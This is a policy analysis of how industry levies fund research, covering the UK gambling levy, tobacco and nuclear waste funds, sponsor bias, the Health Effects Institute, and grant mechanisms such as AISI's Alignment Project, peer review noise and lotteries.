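The largest award is for an evidence centre that the universities of Glasgow, Sheffield and Swansea and King's College London run together. It opened in May 2026 and can cost up to £10 million. Under the competition's terms, it must train PhD students and spend at least a fifth of its money on other activities, such as smaller grants to outside researchers. UKRI also pays for four fellows to work on gambling policy in government bodies.

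Another 19 teams received money for innovation partnerships, which bring universities together with public services, charities and others. UKRI's *Gambling harms research and innovation partnerships* allows each team to spend up to £150,000 over a year finding partners and preparing a bid for a much larger project. The larger projects can cost up to £5 million each and run for four years from September 2027. The whole scheme has up to £50 million, enough for ten or eleven projects of the maximum size, so many of the 19 teams will have to accept less or be turned down. Paying teams to prepare bids is a sensible way to attract newcomers, who have no earlier gambling projects to build on.

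In September 2026, UKRI opened a more conventional competition, *Gambling harms research grants*, with £18 million for projects of up to £2 million each and a deadline of 8 December. UKRI pays 80 per cent of a project's cost and universities must pay the rest, which is £400,000 on a £2 million project. A university with no record in gambling research may hesitate to commit that much.

Critics of the old system are prominent in the new one. Heather Wardle, the first signatory of the 2020 letter, leads the centre, and six of the 19 partnership leaders also signed it. The field is so small that it is unsurprising that they won some of the awards, but its size also makes it harder to find expert reviewers with no connection to the applicants.

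The money has probably gone out more slowly than it came in. The centre and the partnerships were due to start on 27 April 2026, after the 2025-26 financial year ended. Even with every award at its maximum, the reviews, the centre and the first year of the partnerships would come to about £14.5 million, against a budget of £22.1 million for 2025-26 alone. The fellowships, running costs and the Commission's research would account for some of the difference. UKRI also moved the start of the larger partnership projects from October 2026 to September 2027. A slow start is better than giving £22 million a year to a field that cannot yet use it, provided that the unspent money stays available for research.

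Researchers also need to believe that the money will last. The programme runs until 2030, with the possibility of an extension, but a four-year project that starts in September 2027 would end in 2031. UKRI plans to review these projects partway through, in line with the levy's financial cycle, and can stop funding them. That protects the budget but makes gambling research a riskier career choice.

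### The dispute over industry partners

UKRI opened the competition for the centre in June 2025. Companies that pay the levy could not host an award, but the early rules allowed them to take part in other ways. UKRI's *Gambling harms research and innovation partnerships (Grant)* described partnerships with outside organisations, including industry, as "essential" and encouraged teams to include co-leaders from industry. UKRI used "industry" to mean businesses in general, but it did not exclude gambling companies and expected them to have some role.

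Public health researchers criticised these terms in *Doomed to failure* (2025), published in the medical journal BMJ. They argued that the safeguards were too weak to protect research from industry influence and that the new programme would face the same accusations of bias as GambleAware, according to Focus Gaming News' *Researchers claim studies funded by new UK gambling levy could have conflict*.

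Will Prochaska, who directs a campaign against gambling advertising, told Times Higher Education that the choice of topics was also a problem. He thinks the industry is comfortable with studies of why certain people become addicted, but not with studies of its products and advertisements. Both kinds of research can be sound, but the first tends to lead to therapy and the second to restrictions on companies. Prochaska overstated his case when he said the gambling industry could have written UKRI's list of topics, since the early list already included targeted advertising and the design of gambling algorithms. But UKRI later added "commercial" factors to one topic and created a new topic on the practices of gambling companies, so the critics had found a real gap.

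*The battle for the gambling levy millions* (2025), a blog post hostile to the campaigners, accused UKRI of changing its terms under pressure from anti-gambling academics. It also mocked researchers for becoming interested in gambling once funding was available. But a programme meant to enlarge a small field has to attract researchers who are new to it.

UKRI told Times Higher Education that applicants did not have to work with the gambling industry. Its revised terms, which UKRI published in stages between July and September, bar companies that pay the levy from receiving any of the research money and restrict them from adding their own. UKRI also does not expect researchers to take money from these companies while they hold one of its grants. Other contact with the industry needs UKRI's approval in advance and has to be brief, for a specific purpose and essential to the research. Four further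 conditions apply:

- the company provides no direct funding and does not co-author the work;
- the researchers declare the contact openly and it goes through ethical review;
- there are safeguards against undue influence;
- the public benefit clearly outweighs the risk.

The exception exists mainly because companies have data that researchers need. An online casino can record every bet a customer makes, while a survey relies on what people remember and are willing to admit. Under these rules a researcher can ask for those records without giving the company a share in the project. The company can still refuse, or share data only for studies it expects to like.

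Some critics wanted to go further and bar, for at least three years, anyone who had taken money from GambleAware or similar bodies. Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist at Goldsmiths, University of London, considered a five-year gap good practice. McAlaney replied that this would exclude nearly every established gambling researcher in the country. In its guidance to applicants, UKRI (2025) sided with McAlaney, reasoning that past industry funding should not disqualify anyone because there had been little other money for gambling research. This was the practical choice, because a ban would have removed most of the people who could train newcomers when the programme most needed them.

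Researchers now have to disclose financial and family ties to the industry, and any part they play in campaigns about gambling. A conflict does not automatically exclude them, according to UKRI's form (2026). Asking about campaigning is reasonable, because someone who has publicly called for a ban on advertising also has a stake in a study of advertising.

The rules still have weak points. The revised terms for the partnerships still encourage co-leaders from industry, a few paragraphs before the restrictions that rule out most gambling companies. Prochaska also worried about organisations that receive gambling money without holding a licence. UKRI shares applications with the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, which helps assess them. That department is responsible for gambling policy, so it may have its own reasons to prefer some findings to others.

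### What the levy has achieved so far

It is too early to know whether the research is reducing harm, because the centre has been open for about half a year and the larger partnership projects have not begun. The government has promised an annual report on the levy's finances and progress. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked for a breakdown of spending. Murray (2026), replying for the government in *Gambling*, pointed to a December statement (Murray, 2025) that gives the percentages for research, prevention and treatment but not how much each had spent.

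The 2030 review will come less than three years after the larger projects start, so it may have to judge them mostly on how many people they have trained and what they have published. UKRI cites an estimate that harmful gambling costs the British economy about £1.4 billion a year. Research at £22.1 million a year would pay for itself if it reduced that cost by 1.6 per cent. But treatment and prevention are also expanding, and the government is introducing new rules for gambling companies, so it will be hard to tell how much of any improvement came from the research.

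## How levy money is diverted, and how payers influence research

Even a levy that raises enough money can fail to produce useful research. The government may spend the money on something else or leave it unspent, and the companies that pay may steer researchers away from questions that could hurt them. There are several large-scale examples of these failures involving tobacco, nuclear waste, medicines and car exhaust, but few involving mines, reactors and betting shops.

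### The case for and against earmarking

The usual protection against diversion is earmarking, a legal rule that the government may spend the revenue from a charge only on a named purpose. Researchers with an earmarked income don't have to compete with hospitals and schools in every annual budget, so they can plan and staff long projects. Earmarking also makes a charge easier for companies to accept, because they can see what they are paying for and complain if they don't get it.

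The main drawback of earmarking is that the fund's income depends on the levy base rather than on how much research is needed. Suppose a levy raises 20 a year and the worthwhile projects cost 12. The fund has to save the other 8 or spend it on weak projects. If a new hazard then raises the cost of the worthwhile projects to 40, the fund still has only 20, and a government that has earmarked much of its revenue has less left to help.

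Money is also fungible, so a levy can replace existing funding instead of adding to it. Suppose a government already spends £10 million a year on research into a hazard, and a new levy raises another £10 million for the same purpose. The government can spend the levy on research and withdraw its own £10 million. It has obeyed the law, but there is no more research than before, and the levy has in effect paid for whatever the government did with the money it saved. Only the part of a levy above what the government would have spent anyway is certain to fund extra research, so a levy of £30 million would guarantee £20 million of new research.

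The risk that a government will withdraw its own funding once a levy begins matters less in a neglected field. Britain's research councils had spent very little on gambling research before the levy, so the government had almost nothing to withdraw. Where public funding is already substantial, the law can require the government to maintain it. Such a requirement works for a few years, but it becomes steadily harder to say what the government would have spent without the levy.

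### Tobacco money without an earmark, and with one

In 1998, the largest American cigarette companies agreed to make annual payments to 46 states to end lawsuits over the cost of treating smokers. The other four states had settled separately. *Broken Promises to Our Children*, from the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network, estimates the payments at $246 billion over the first 25 years. States had promised to use a significant share of the money to reduce smoking, but the settlement did not require them to.

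In fiscal year 2026, the states expect $7 billion from the settlement and $14.7 billion from tobacco taxes, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total FY2026 State Tobacco Prevention Spending vs. State Tobacco Revenue*. They are spending $728.6 million on preventing smoking and helping people quit. That is 3.4 per cent of this revenue and 22 per cent of the $3.3 billion that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, recommends. The 3.4 per cent figure overstates the diversion, since many states never promised to spend their tobacco taxes on prevention, but the spending is only about a tenth of the settlement money alone.

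The percentage can also rise without any increase in spending. In fiscal 2024, the states spent the same $728.6 million, which the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network calculated was 2.8 per cent of their tobacco revenue that year. The share has risen since then only because revenue fell from $25.9 billion to $21.7 billion. States spent more in 2025 but then cut $36.2 million, according to Columbia Gorge News.

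Kentucky received $94.4 million from the settlement and directed none of it specifically to tobacco prevention, according to The Lexington Times' *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags*. In Colorado, the largest share of the settlement money, 28.7 per cent, pays for nurses to visit new mothers at home, according to the Colorado General Assembly (2026). Colorado also spends $202.8 million from a newer nicotine tax on preschool, but that money was not diverted, because voters approved the tax for preschool. Home visits and preschool may do more good than another campaign against smoking. The settlement let each state decide every year how to spend its money, and states usually chose other uses over smoking prevention.

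In 1988, California voters passed Proposition 99, which added 25 cents to the tax on a pack of cigarettes and reserved 5 per cent of the proceeds for research and 20 per cent for health education. Proposition 56 added another $2 a pack in 2016 and also set aside part of that for research. The University of California's Tobacco-Related Disease Research Program awards the research money through competitive grants.

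Despite the earmark, the state legislature moved money from the education and research accounts to medical care in the mid-1990s. Health groups sued, and the courts ruled that the legislature could change the measure only in ways that served its original purposes. The research programme is still making grants more than 35 years after the vote. It seems to have survived because the law named a percentage and gave outsiders grounds to sue, while the other states' promises about the settlement did neither.

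### The Nuclear Waste Fund

An earmark can stop a government from spending levy money on other things without ensuring that it spends the money on the intended purpose. Under a 1982 law, American nuclear power companies paid 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour into the Nuclear Waste Fund, about $750 million a year, and the government promised to start taking away their used fuel by 1998. The government spent billions studying a disposal site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but the state fought the plan, the Obama administration abandoned it, and Congress has provided almost no money for it since.

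In 2013, a federal appeals court ordered the Department of Energy to propose cutting the charge to zero, because the department could not show how much money it needed for a programme it had stopped. Companies stopped paying in 2014. The balance has kept growing through interest and is now roughly $50 billion, while the used fuel remains at power plants around the country. The government has also paid the companies more than $10 billion in damages for the broken promise, using general revenue because the courts would not let it use the fund.

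Local opposition explains most of this failure, but the budget rules made it worse. The fund holds government bonds, so the Treasury borrowed the companies' money and spent it on other things. The charge counted as income and made the federal deficit look smaller, which gave Congress a reason to keep collecting it. Spending from the fund needed a vote in Congress each year and had to fit under the same spending limits as other programmes, so Congress also had a reason to leave the money unspent.

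Finland's nuclear waste fund is outside the state budget, and in 2023 its research part granted slightly more than it collected. Comparing it with a fund that must pay for a disposal site is not quite fair, because money is much easier to spend on research grants. But a levy law can copy the Finnish arrangement by letting the fund's board award grants without an annual vote.

### How sponsors affect findings

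Most of the evidence on influence comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined 75 papers that each compared studies of drugs or medical devices with different sponsors. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51).

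The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment), so careless methods did not explain the gap. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. A funder who checks only whether a study followed good methods would therefore miss much of the problem. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. It found only four papers on side effects, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

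The comparison has a weakness, because companies may simply pay for trials of better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials in which different sponsors tested the same antidepressants and antipsychotics against the same rivals. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded by its maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three that Wyeth did not fund. Across all the drugs, a medicine appeared 49 per cent more effective when its maker was involved.

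Most of this difference arose because trials that made the sponsor's drug look good were more likely to be published. The gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, which makes an unwelcome result harder to hide. Other practices were changing in the same years, so registration may not explain all of the decline. Dosage, trial length and the choice of patients explained little of the difference.

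Adding a second funder does not necessarily solve the problem. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded by industry alone and 80 per cent of those it funded with others. Companies may prefer to fund a trial alone when they expect a favourable result, so the difference may not come from the funding. By contrast, *Industry affiliation influence on randomized controlled trials for platelet-rich plasma* found no significant link between industry affiliation and results in research on one treatment for tennis elbow, although such a narrow field may have too few trials to reveal an effect of the size that Cochrane found.

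The meat industry offers a closer comparison with a levy. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 studies of meat and health. Of the 78 with ties to the industry, 69 per cent reached conclusions favourable to meat, compared with 9 per cent of the 323 with no ties. Favourable conclusions were about eight times as common among studies with industry ties. The review's headline figure of 16 is an odds ratio, adjusted for the quality and design of the studies. Odds ratios exaggerate the difference when an outcome is common in one group.

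Most of the industry's money came through associations, especially the American beef and pork "checkoffs", which are compulsory levies that producers pay on the animals they sell. The levies fund advertising as well as research. Making a levy compulsory therefore does not protect research from the payers' influence if their representatives choose the projects.

The studies may also have asked different questions. A trial of whether beef provides enough iron is more likely to please farmers than a study of beef and bowel cancer, even if both are honest. Teimouri and colleagues did not adjust for this difference. A funder who can choose the question has less need to influence the results in other ways. Only three of the 63 industry-funded studies declared that the sponsor took an active part in the design or analysis.

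### How the tobacco industry's council chose projects

American cigarette companies deliberately influenced research through their choice of which questions to fund. In January 1954, soon after several studies linked smoking to lung cancer, they announced in newspapers that they would pay for research into tobacco and health. The body they set up, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, had an advisory board of respected outside scientists who awarded grants. Much of the money went to general research on how cancer and other diseases develop. This research could be excellent without testing whether cigarettes cause those diseases.

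The companies' lawyers separately picked "special projects" for scientists whose findings or testimony might help in court, and these projects did not go through the advisory board's normal review. The public learned how this worked largely from internal documents that the companies had to hand over in lawsuits. The research was part of a longer campaign. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* describes how the industry also denied and distorted the evidence that smoke harms non-smokers. The 1998 settlement required the companies to close the council.

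Peer review of each grant would not have exposed the problem, because many of the grants were good. An outsider would have had to notice what was missing from the whole list of projects, as critics of Britain's gambling programme did when they objected to its early list of topics.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit organisation in Boston, is probably the best-known attempt to use an industry's money for research without letting the industry influence it. In 1977, Congress required vehicle makers to test whether their emissions harmed health. The companies and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other, and Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, recalls a period of "dueling, defensive science". The companies and the EPA agreed to fund a single institute in roughly equal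 shares, and it opened in 1980. Greenbaum was HEI's president, so this is the institute's own account.

The head of the EPA and the companies must both approve each member of HEI's board, so either side can veto anyone it thinks is biased. No board member can work for a sponsor. The board appoints two scientific committees without needing the sponsors' approval.

According to the Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025), sponsors can suggest topics for the institute's five-year plan, but the Research Committee decides the priorities and writes the calls for applications. Outside experts score the applications, the committee compares the best ones, and the board approves the final selection. The committee then follows each study's progress. Independent auditors check studies midway if they involve human subjects or are likely to affect regulation.

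When a study ends, a separate Review Committee evaluates it. Its members had no part in choosing or supervising the study, so they have no earlier decision to defend. Greenbaum (2012) told Congress in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions* that at least two statisticians work on each review and that HEI has a contractual right to see the underlying data. The committee publishes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses alongside the researchers' report.

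HEI publishes the report whatever the result. Researchers can also write papers for journals, but they must report every analysis they performed to HEI, including those that found nothing. This rule addresses the publication bias that Oostrom found in drug trials. HEI also takes no position on policy, because its board worries that people would read its later findings as a defence of its earlier opinions.

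HEI, like the funders of gambling research in Britain, does not exclude scientists merely because they once took industry money. Greenbaum argued that a strict ban would rule out some of the best experts, and that only a real and current conflict should disqualify someone.

### How well has it worked?

GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) reported congressional auditors' review of HEI after six years. The auditors judged its research to be of high quality and found no reason to stop funding it. Officials from both the EPA and the industry considered the work credible and objective. But HEI had finished only four of its 49 projects, so the auditors were judging the process more than the results. The EPA considered at least 44 per cent of the research, though possibly less than half, highly relevant to its current decisions.

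The auditors also noted that the EPA got $2 of research for each federal dollar, because the industry paid half the bill. The arrangement was therefore cheap for taxpayers, but the same research might have cost less, or more, if the EPA had commissioned it alone.

In the late 1990s, industry groups and members of Congress questioned two large studies that linked fine particles in the air to early death. The EPA had based new limits on these particles partly on those studies. HEI obtained the original data and had a new team repeat the analysis. Its 2000 report confirmed the link. Companies whose engines produce such particles provided half of HEI's core funding, so the report is stronger evidence of HEI's independence than its sponsors' good opinion of it.

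For two decades after the report, some members of Congress continued to object to rules that relied on these studies, because the participants' medical details were confidential and outsiders could not check the data. HEI could show that independent scientists had reached the same answer, but opponents still had to trust HEI.

The institute's newer energy programme studies pollution from oil and gas production with money from the EPA, the oil and gas industry and foundations. The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists employees of ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, among the programme's peer reviewers for the year, along with an EPA scientist. Both the company and the association fund HEI. The list does not show which documents they reviewed, and the committees make the final decisions. Still, their inclusion seems at odds with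 HEI's promise that peer review of the research it funds is independent of sponsors.

A more convincing test would compare HEI's findings with those of other funders on the same pollutants, as Oostrom did with drugs. Praise from sponsors and auditors is no substitute for that comparison, though the 2000 report makes it unlikely that HEI simply protects the car industry.

### The government's share falls

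HEI's design guards against pressure from companies, but its budget also depends on the government. In 2011, the EPA gave it $25 million for five years, according to Environmental Protection's *EPA Awards $25M to Support HEI Research on Air Quality* (2011). The EPA reports giving it the same amount for April 2020 to March 2025. The next grant did not start until September 2025 and is worth $15 million over five years, according to HigherGov, a database of federal awards. After inflation, that is less than half the value of the 2011 grant.

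The accounts in the annual report already show the change:

| HEI's finances, year to June | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the main air pollution programme | $4.30 million | $2.22 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.38 million | $5.14 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.27 million | $5.25 million |
| Total income | $12.97 million | $13.25 million |
| Total spending | $15.15 million | $15.74 million |
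| Net assets at the end of the year | $8.37 million | $5.88 million |

The EPA's total contribution rose in 2025, but the increase was for energy research. The new grant averages $3 million a year for the main programme. If industry contributions stay near $5.25 million and most go to that programme, companies will provide well over half of its budget. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* now describes the funding as "typically" balanced.

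HEI could restore the balance by taking less from companies, but the programme would then lose two dollars for every dollar the government withdrew. If each side's contribution over five years were $15 million instead of $25 million, the total would be $30 million instead of $50 million. The institute has to choose between a smaller budget and greater dependence on the industry, and it can't use its reserves to put off the choice for long. It lost about $2.5 million in 2025, and donors have restricted the use of almost two-thirds of the remaining reserves.

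More cuts are possible. In June 2026, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed cutting the EPA's budget by 20 per cent for fiscal 2027, after a cut of nearly 4 per cent in the final 2026 budget, according to the committee's summary. The EPA has also moved to close its Office of Research and Development, which HEI lists among its sponsors. The National Environmental Health Association (2026) urged Congress to stop the closure. The new HEI grant has some protection because it comes from the EPA's air office.

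### When the industry shrinks

A fund can be free of the payers' control and still depend on their commercial success, as with cigarette taxes. California's 1988 measure gives research 1.25 cents for each pack sold, which comes to $25 million a year if smokers buy 2 billion packs and $6.25 million if they buy 500 million. Research that helps people quit therefore reduces the budget for more research. The Colorado General Assembly also expects the state's income from the tobacco settlement and an older tobacco tax to keep falling.

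A levy that depends on sales can influence research even if nobody puts pressure on researchers. The fund's managers may hope that sales hold up, and may prefer projects that make a product slightly safer over projects that could lead to a ban. In AI, this influence would probably come from the fund's dependence on developers' growth. If the levy were a percentage of developers' revenue, safety findings that led companies to delay a new model would also reduce the research budget.

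A reserve weakens the link for a while. If a levy raises 10 in its first year and 5 per cent less each year after that, it raises about 80 over ten years, ignoring interest. The fund can then spend 8 every year by saving during the first five years and drawing on the savings during the last five. The reserve peaks at about 5 and is empty by the eleventh year, when the levy raises only 6. A reserve gives researchers time to finish their projects, but it cannot replace income that is permanently lost. It also has to be safe from the legislature and available to the fund's board, or it may end up like a smaller Nuclear Waste Fund.

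Fixing the budget for several years lets researchers publish unwelcome findings without immediately losing income. HEI has worked this way for decades, with five-year grants tied to its five-year plans. The main risk of losing funding then comes at renewal, as HEI found in 2025. Agreeing on the next budget a year or two before the current one ends would at least give the fund time to adjust.

The strongest protection is to fix the total and let the rate vary. For example, if the government decides that research needs 10 a year, it divides that amount among the companies by market share. The charge is 0.01 per unit if the industry makes 1,000 units, and 0.02 if output falls to 500. The research budget stays the same, and each company can still reduce its own bill by selling less. Australia's financial regulator uses a similar method to recover the previous year's costs from the firms it oversees.

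A fixed total also causes problems as companies close, because those that remain each pay more and have a stronger reason to lobby for a smaller budget. Some hazards, such as used nuclear fuel and lung disease in retired miners, outlast the industry that caused them. The law would therefore need to cap the rate and use general taxation to fund any research the remaining companies could no longer afford.

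## How competitive grants are awarded

Most public research funders choose between proposals by holding a competition, as ACARP does for coal research. The main example in AI is the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs it with voluntary contributions from governments, companies and philanthropists.

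### From the call to the contract

A competition starts with a call for proposals, which sets out the subject, the money available and the deadline. The UK government announced the Alignment Project, backed by more than £15 million, on 30 July 2025 in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits, because experiments on large models can cost more than a university can afford. Grants would normally be between £50,000 and £1 million, and applicants had six weeks to apply.

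Funders next check who is eligible. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, universities, non-profits and companies could apply, subject to checks on their finances and legal status. Companies might receive an investment in exchange for shares instead of a grant. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation, which ruled out most PhD students.

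Applicants then sent a proposal, with up to 500 words on the problem and their solution, 500 on what they would deliver and when, and 200 on the budget. AISI's researchers judged whether the project was relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and whether the team could carry it out. A proposal had to meet all five criteria, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

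AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. If they all reached the word limits, they totalled almost a million words. AISI had planned to announce the shortlist a week after the deadline, and if it kept to that schedule, its reviewers cannot have spent long on each proposal.

AISI shortlisted 101 applicants and gave each a "research sponsor", an expert who spent three or four weeks helping to improve the full proposal and its budget. Sponsors had no vote on the result, because they might have favoured projects they had helped to design. Other expert reviewers assessed the full proposals before a board made the final decisions. To save time, AISI gave no individual feedback to the roughly 700 teams that missed the shortlist, so they were not told why they had been rejected.

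AISI announced the winners in February 2026 in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By then OpenAI, Microsoft and others had joined, and the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. This averages £450,000 per project. The 60 projects are in eight countries, and about 7.5 per cent of applicants succeeded. One winner is LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is also on the Alignment Project's advisory board. Such overlaps are hard to avoid because the field is small, as it is in gambling research. AISI's rules require it to consider conflicts of interest during assessment.

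Winners sign a funding agreement, which is usually not negotiable. They own what they invent but must let the Alignment Project use it for free. AISI covers all eligible costs, whereas UKRI covers only 80 per cent of costs on its gambling research grants. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers report their progress. A university can easily wait a month, but a new non-profit may struggle to pay salaries in the meantime.

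Companies that fund the Alignment Project, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, have more influence than sponsors of the Health Effects Institute. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria. A developer could therefore decline to support research that might embarrass it, although other funders could still pay for the work.

The UK government promised a second round for the summer of 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI later told applicants in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. AISI had invited unsuccessful teams to revise their proposals for future rounds, so the change wasted some of their work.

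### Reviewers of the same proposal disagree

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research. They collected scores and written critiques from 43 reviewers on 25 real applications. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications. Reviewers also disagreed about how much a given number of weaknesses should worsen a score.

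The NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so the reviewers had no bad ones to reject. Reviewers can agree more easily that a poor proposal should fail than on which good one is best. Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) studied a more typical mixture of 2,705 Australian medical proposals in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*. They resampled the panel members' scores to simulate other panels' decisions. About 9 per cent of the proposals won funding every time and 61 per cent never did. For the other 29 per cent, the result depended on the reviewers.

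AI safety researchers also disagree about which proposals are better. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten of them to score 135 proposals, with four researchers reading each one. The four first scored alone, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. Before the discussion, researchers in different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

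Discussion alone did not help, since agreement between the pairs was 49 per cent afterwards. It reached 68 per cent only where a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, which happened in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. Pier's group found something similar when it recreated NIH panels. Discussion made the members of each panel agree more with each other but made the panels disagree more. Agreement inside a panel is therefore poor evidence that the panel is right. One AI model wrote all the proposals, so they may have been too similar in quality to separate easily, as the NIH applications may also have been.

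A funder can reduce the noise by averaging the scores of more reviewers. If the correlation between two reviewers' scores is *r*, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement, then the correlation between the average scores of two panels of *k* reviewers is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). When *r* is 0.2, this is 0.43 for panels of three and 0.71 for panels of ten. But ten reviews for each of 800 proposals would mean 8,000 reviews, and averaging doesn't help if the correlation between individual reviewers' scores is zero, which is what Pier and colleagues found. Averaging also can't correct a prejudice that all the reviewers share.

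### Applying can cost as much as the prize

Herbert, Barnett and colleagues (2013), in *On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, surveyed Australian scientists who had applied for medical research grants in 2012. The average proposal took 34 working days. Across all 3,727 proposals, that came to about 550 years of work, with salary costs of A$66 million. Only 21 per cent of the proposals won funding, so researchers spent more than 400 of those years on proposals that failed. They found no sign that spending longer on a proposal improved its chances. The estimate relies on researchers' memories of the time they spent.

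Economists use contest models to explain why applicants put so much work into proposals. In a simple version, ten equally able researchers compete for one grant worth £100,000 to the winner. Each chooses how much work to do, and their chance of winning equals their share of the total work. If each does £9,000 worth of work, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning, which is worth £10,000 on average, leaving an average net gain of £1,000.

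When all ten applicants do £9,000 of work, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning and an expected gain of £1,000, and none of them can gain more by changing only their own amount. An applicant who cut their work to £5,000 would have a 5.8 per cent chance and an expected gain of £814, while one who raised it to £13,000 would have a 13.8 per cent chance and an expected gain of £830. All ten therefore stay at £9,000, and together they do £90,000 of work to win £100,000. If they agreed to do £1,000 of work each, their chances would be the same, but any one of them could then gain by working harder.

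In *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, Gross and Bergstrom (2019) model grant competitions in which some researchers have better ideas than others. They conclude that the effort wasted on proposals can approach the value of the research the grants fund, especially when few applicants win. Writing a proposal has some value because it makes researchers plan, but repeatedly polishing it to beat a rival adds little to science.

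In small AI safety competitions, the applicants' combined time can easily be worth as much as the grants on offer. Manifund, a platform that lets donors fund projects directly, reports in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) that grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for $1 million and funded 33. That is $1,721 per application, so if the average applicant put in time worth that much, perhaps two to four days' work, the applicants' combined time was worth the full $1 million. AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* reports that an earlier AISI competition drew more than 300 applications for 20 awards of up to £200,000.

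A short first stage avoids much of the waste. Suppose a short proposal to the Alignment Project took three days to write and a full one took another 15. With 800 short proposals and 101 full ones, applicants would have spent about 3,900 days, or 18 working years. If all 800 had written full proposals at 15 days each, they would have spent 55 working years. But reviewers make the first judgement quickly, so it is probably less reliable.

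### Partial lotteries

Some funders use a lottery to choose between proposals that reviewers cannot reliably rank. In 2022, the British Academy began a trial of this in its small grants for the humanities and social sciences, which are worth up to £10,000. Assessors decide which proposals are good enough, and the Academy selects winners from those at random. It reported a wider mix of ethnic backgrounds and institutions among applicants and winners, and extended the trial. The Academy compared results over time, so other changes may have contributed, and the comparison does not show whether the resulting research was better or worse.

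Lotteries should also save applicants work, because a proposal only has to be good enough to enter the draw, but they may not in practice. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for some exploratory grants since 2013. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants and found that 63 per cent supported the lottery for these grants, but most said it had not changed how long they spent on their applications.

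If each application takes less work, more people may apply. Suppose the funder in the earlier example awards the £100,000 grant by lottery among the proposals that pass, and a passing proposal takes £2,000 of work. Ten applicants would do £20,000 of work between them, but each could expect to gain £8,000, which would attract others. Applying would remain worthwhile until there were 50 applicants, who together would do £100,000 of work. A lottery saves effort only if the funder also limits entry, for example by allowing each researcher one application a year.

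A lottery works best among proposals close to the funding line, with reviewers still choosing the clear winners and rejecting the clear failures. In the grantmaking.ai round, reviewers endorsed 91 proposals, nearly three times as many as received money. A lottery among those 91 would have been transparent and taken little work, though the losing applicants might have found the result harder to accept.

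### Trusted individuals, fast grants and prizes

Regranting replaces the panel with individuals who can each spend a budget at their own discretion. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a philanthropic fund that mainly supports work on catastrophic risks from AI, has about 40 such people, each of whom can approve quick grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. According to Manifund, more than 95 per cent of the applications that SFF evaluated in past main rounds had first received one of these grants.

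A regrantor can act on knowledge that would be hard to put into a proposal, such as how well a researcher performed in an earlier job. A researcher with an unusual idea needs to convince only one person. But regrantors tend to know people like themselves, and a researcher outside their circle may never hear about the money. A levy-funded programme that used regrantors would need to publish each grant and rule out personal conflicts of interest. No controlled study seems to have compared regrantors with panels in AI safety.

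Fast small grants have an open but very short application. BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation, offers up to $20,000 through a form that takes about 15 minutes, and decides in five days on average. At that length, 1,000 applications would take applicants 250 hours in all. A wrong decision also loses little money, as long as the funder does not treat a small grant as a promise of a large one.

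The economist Tyler Cowen and others tried a larger version in 2020 with Fast Grants, which paid for urgent research on COVID-19 and aimed to decide within 48 hours. In a later survey of recipients, 64 per cent said the work would not have happened without the grant. Recipients have a reason to credit the grant, however, and in a pandemic a delay of a few months could make a project pointless. The approach suits AI safety research on models that may be obsolete within a year, but is less suited to an expensive four-year experiment.

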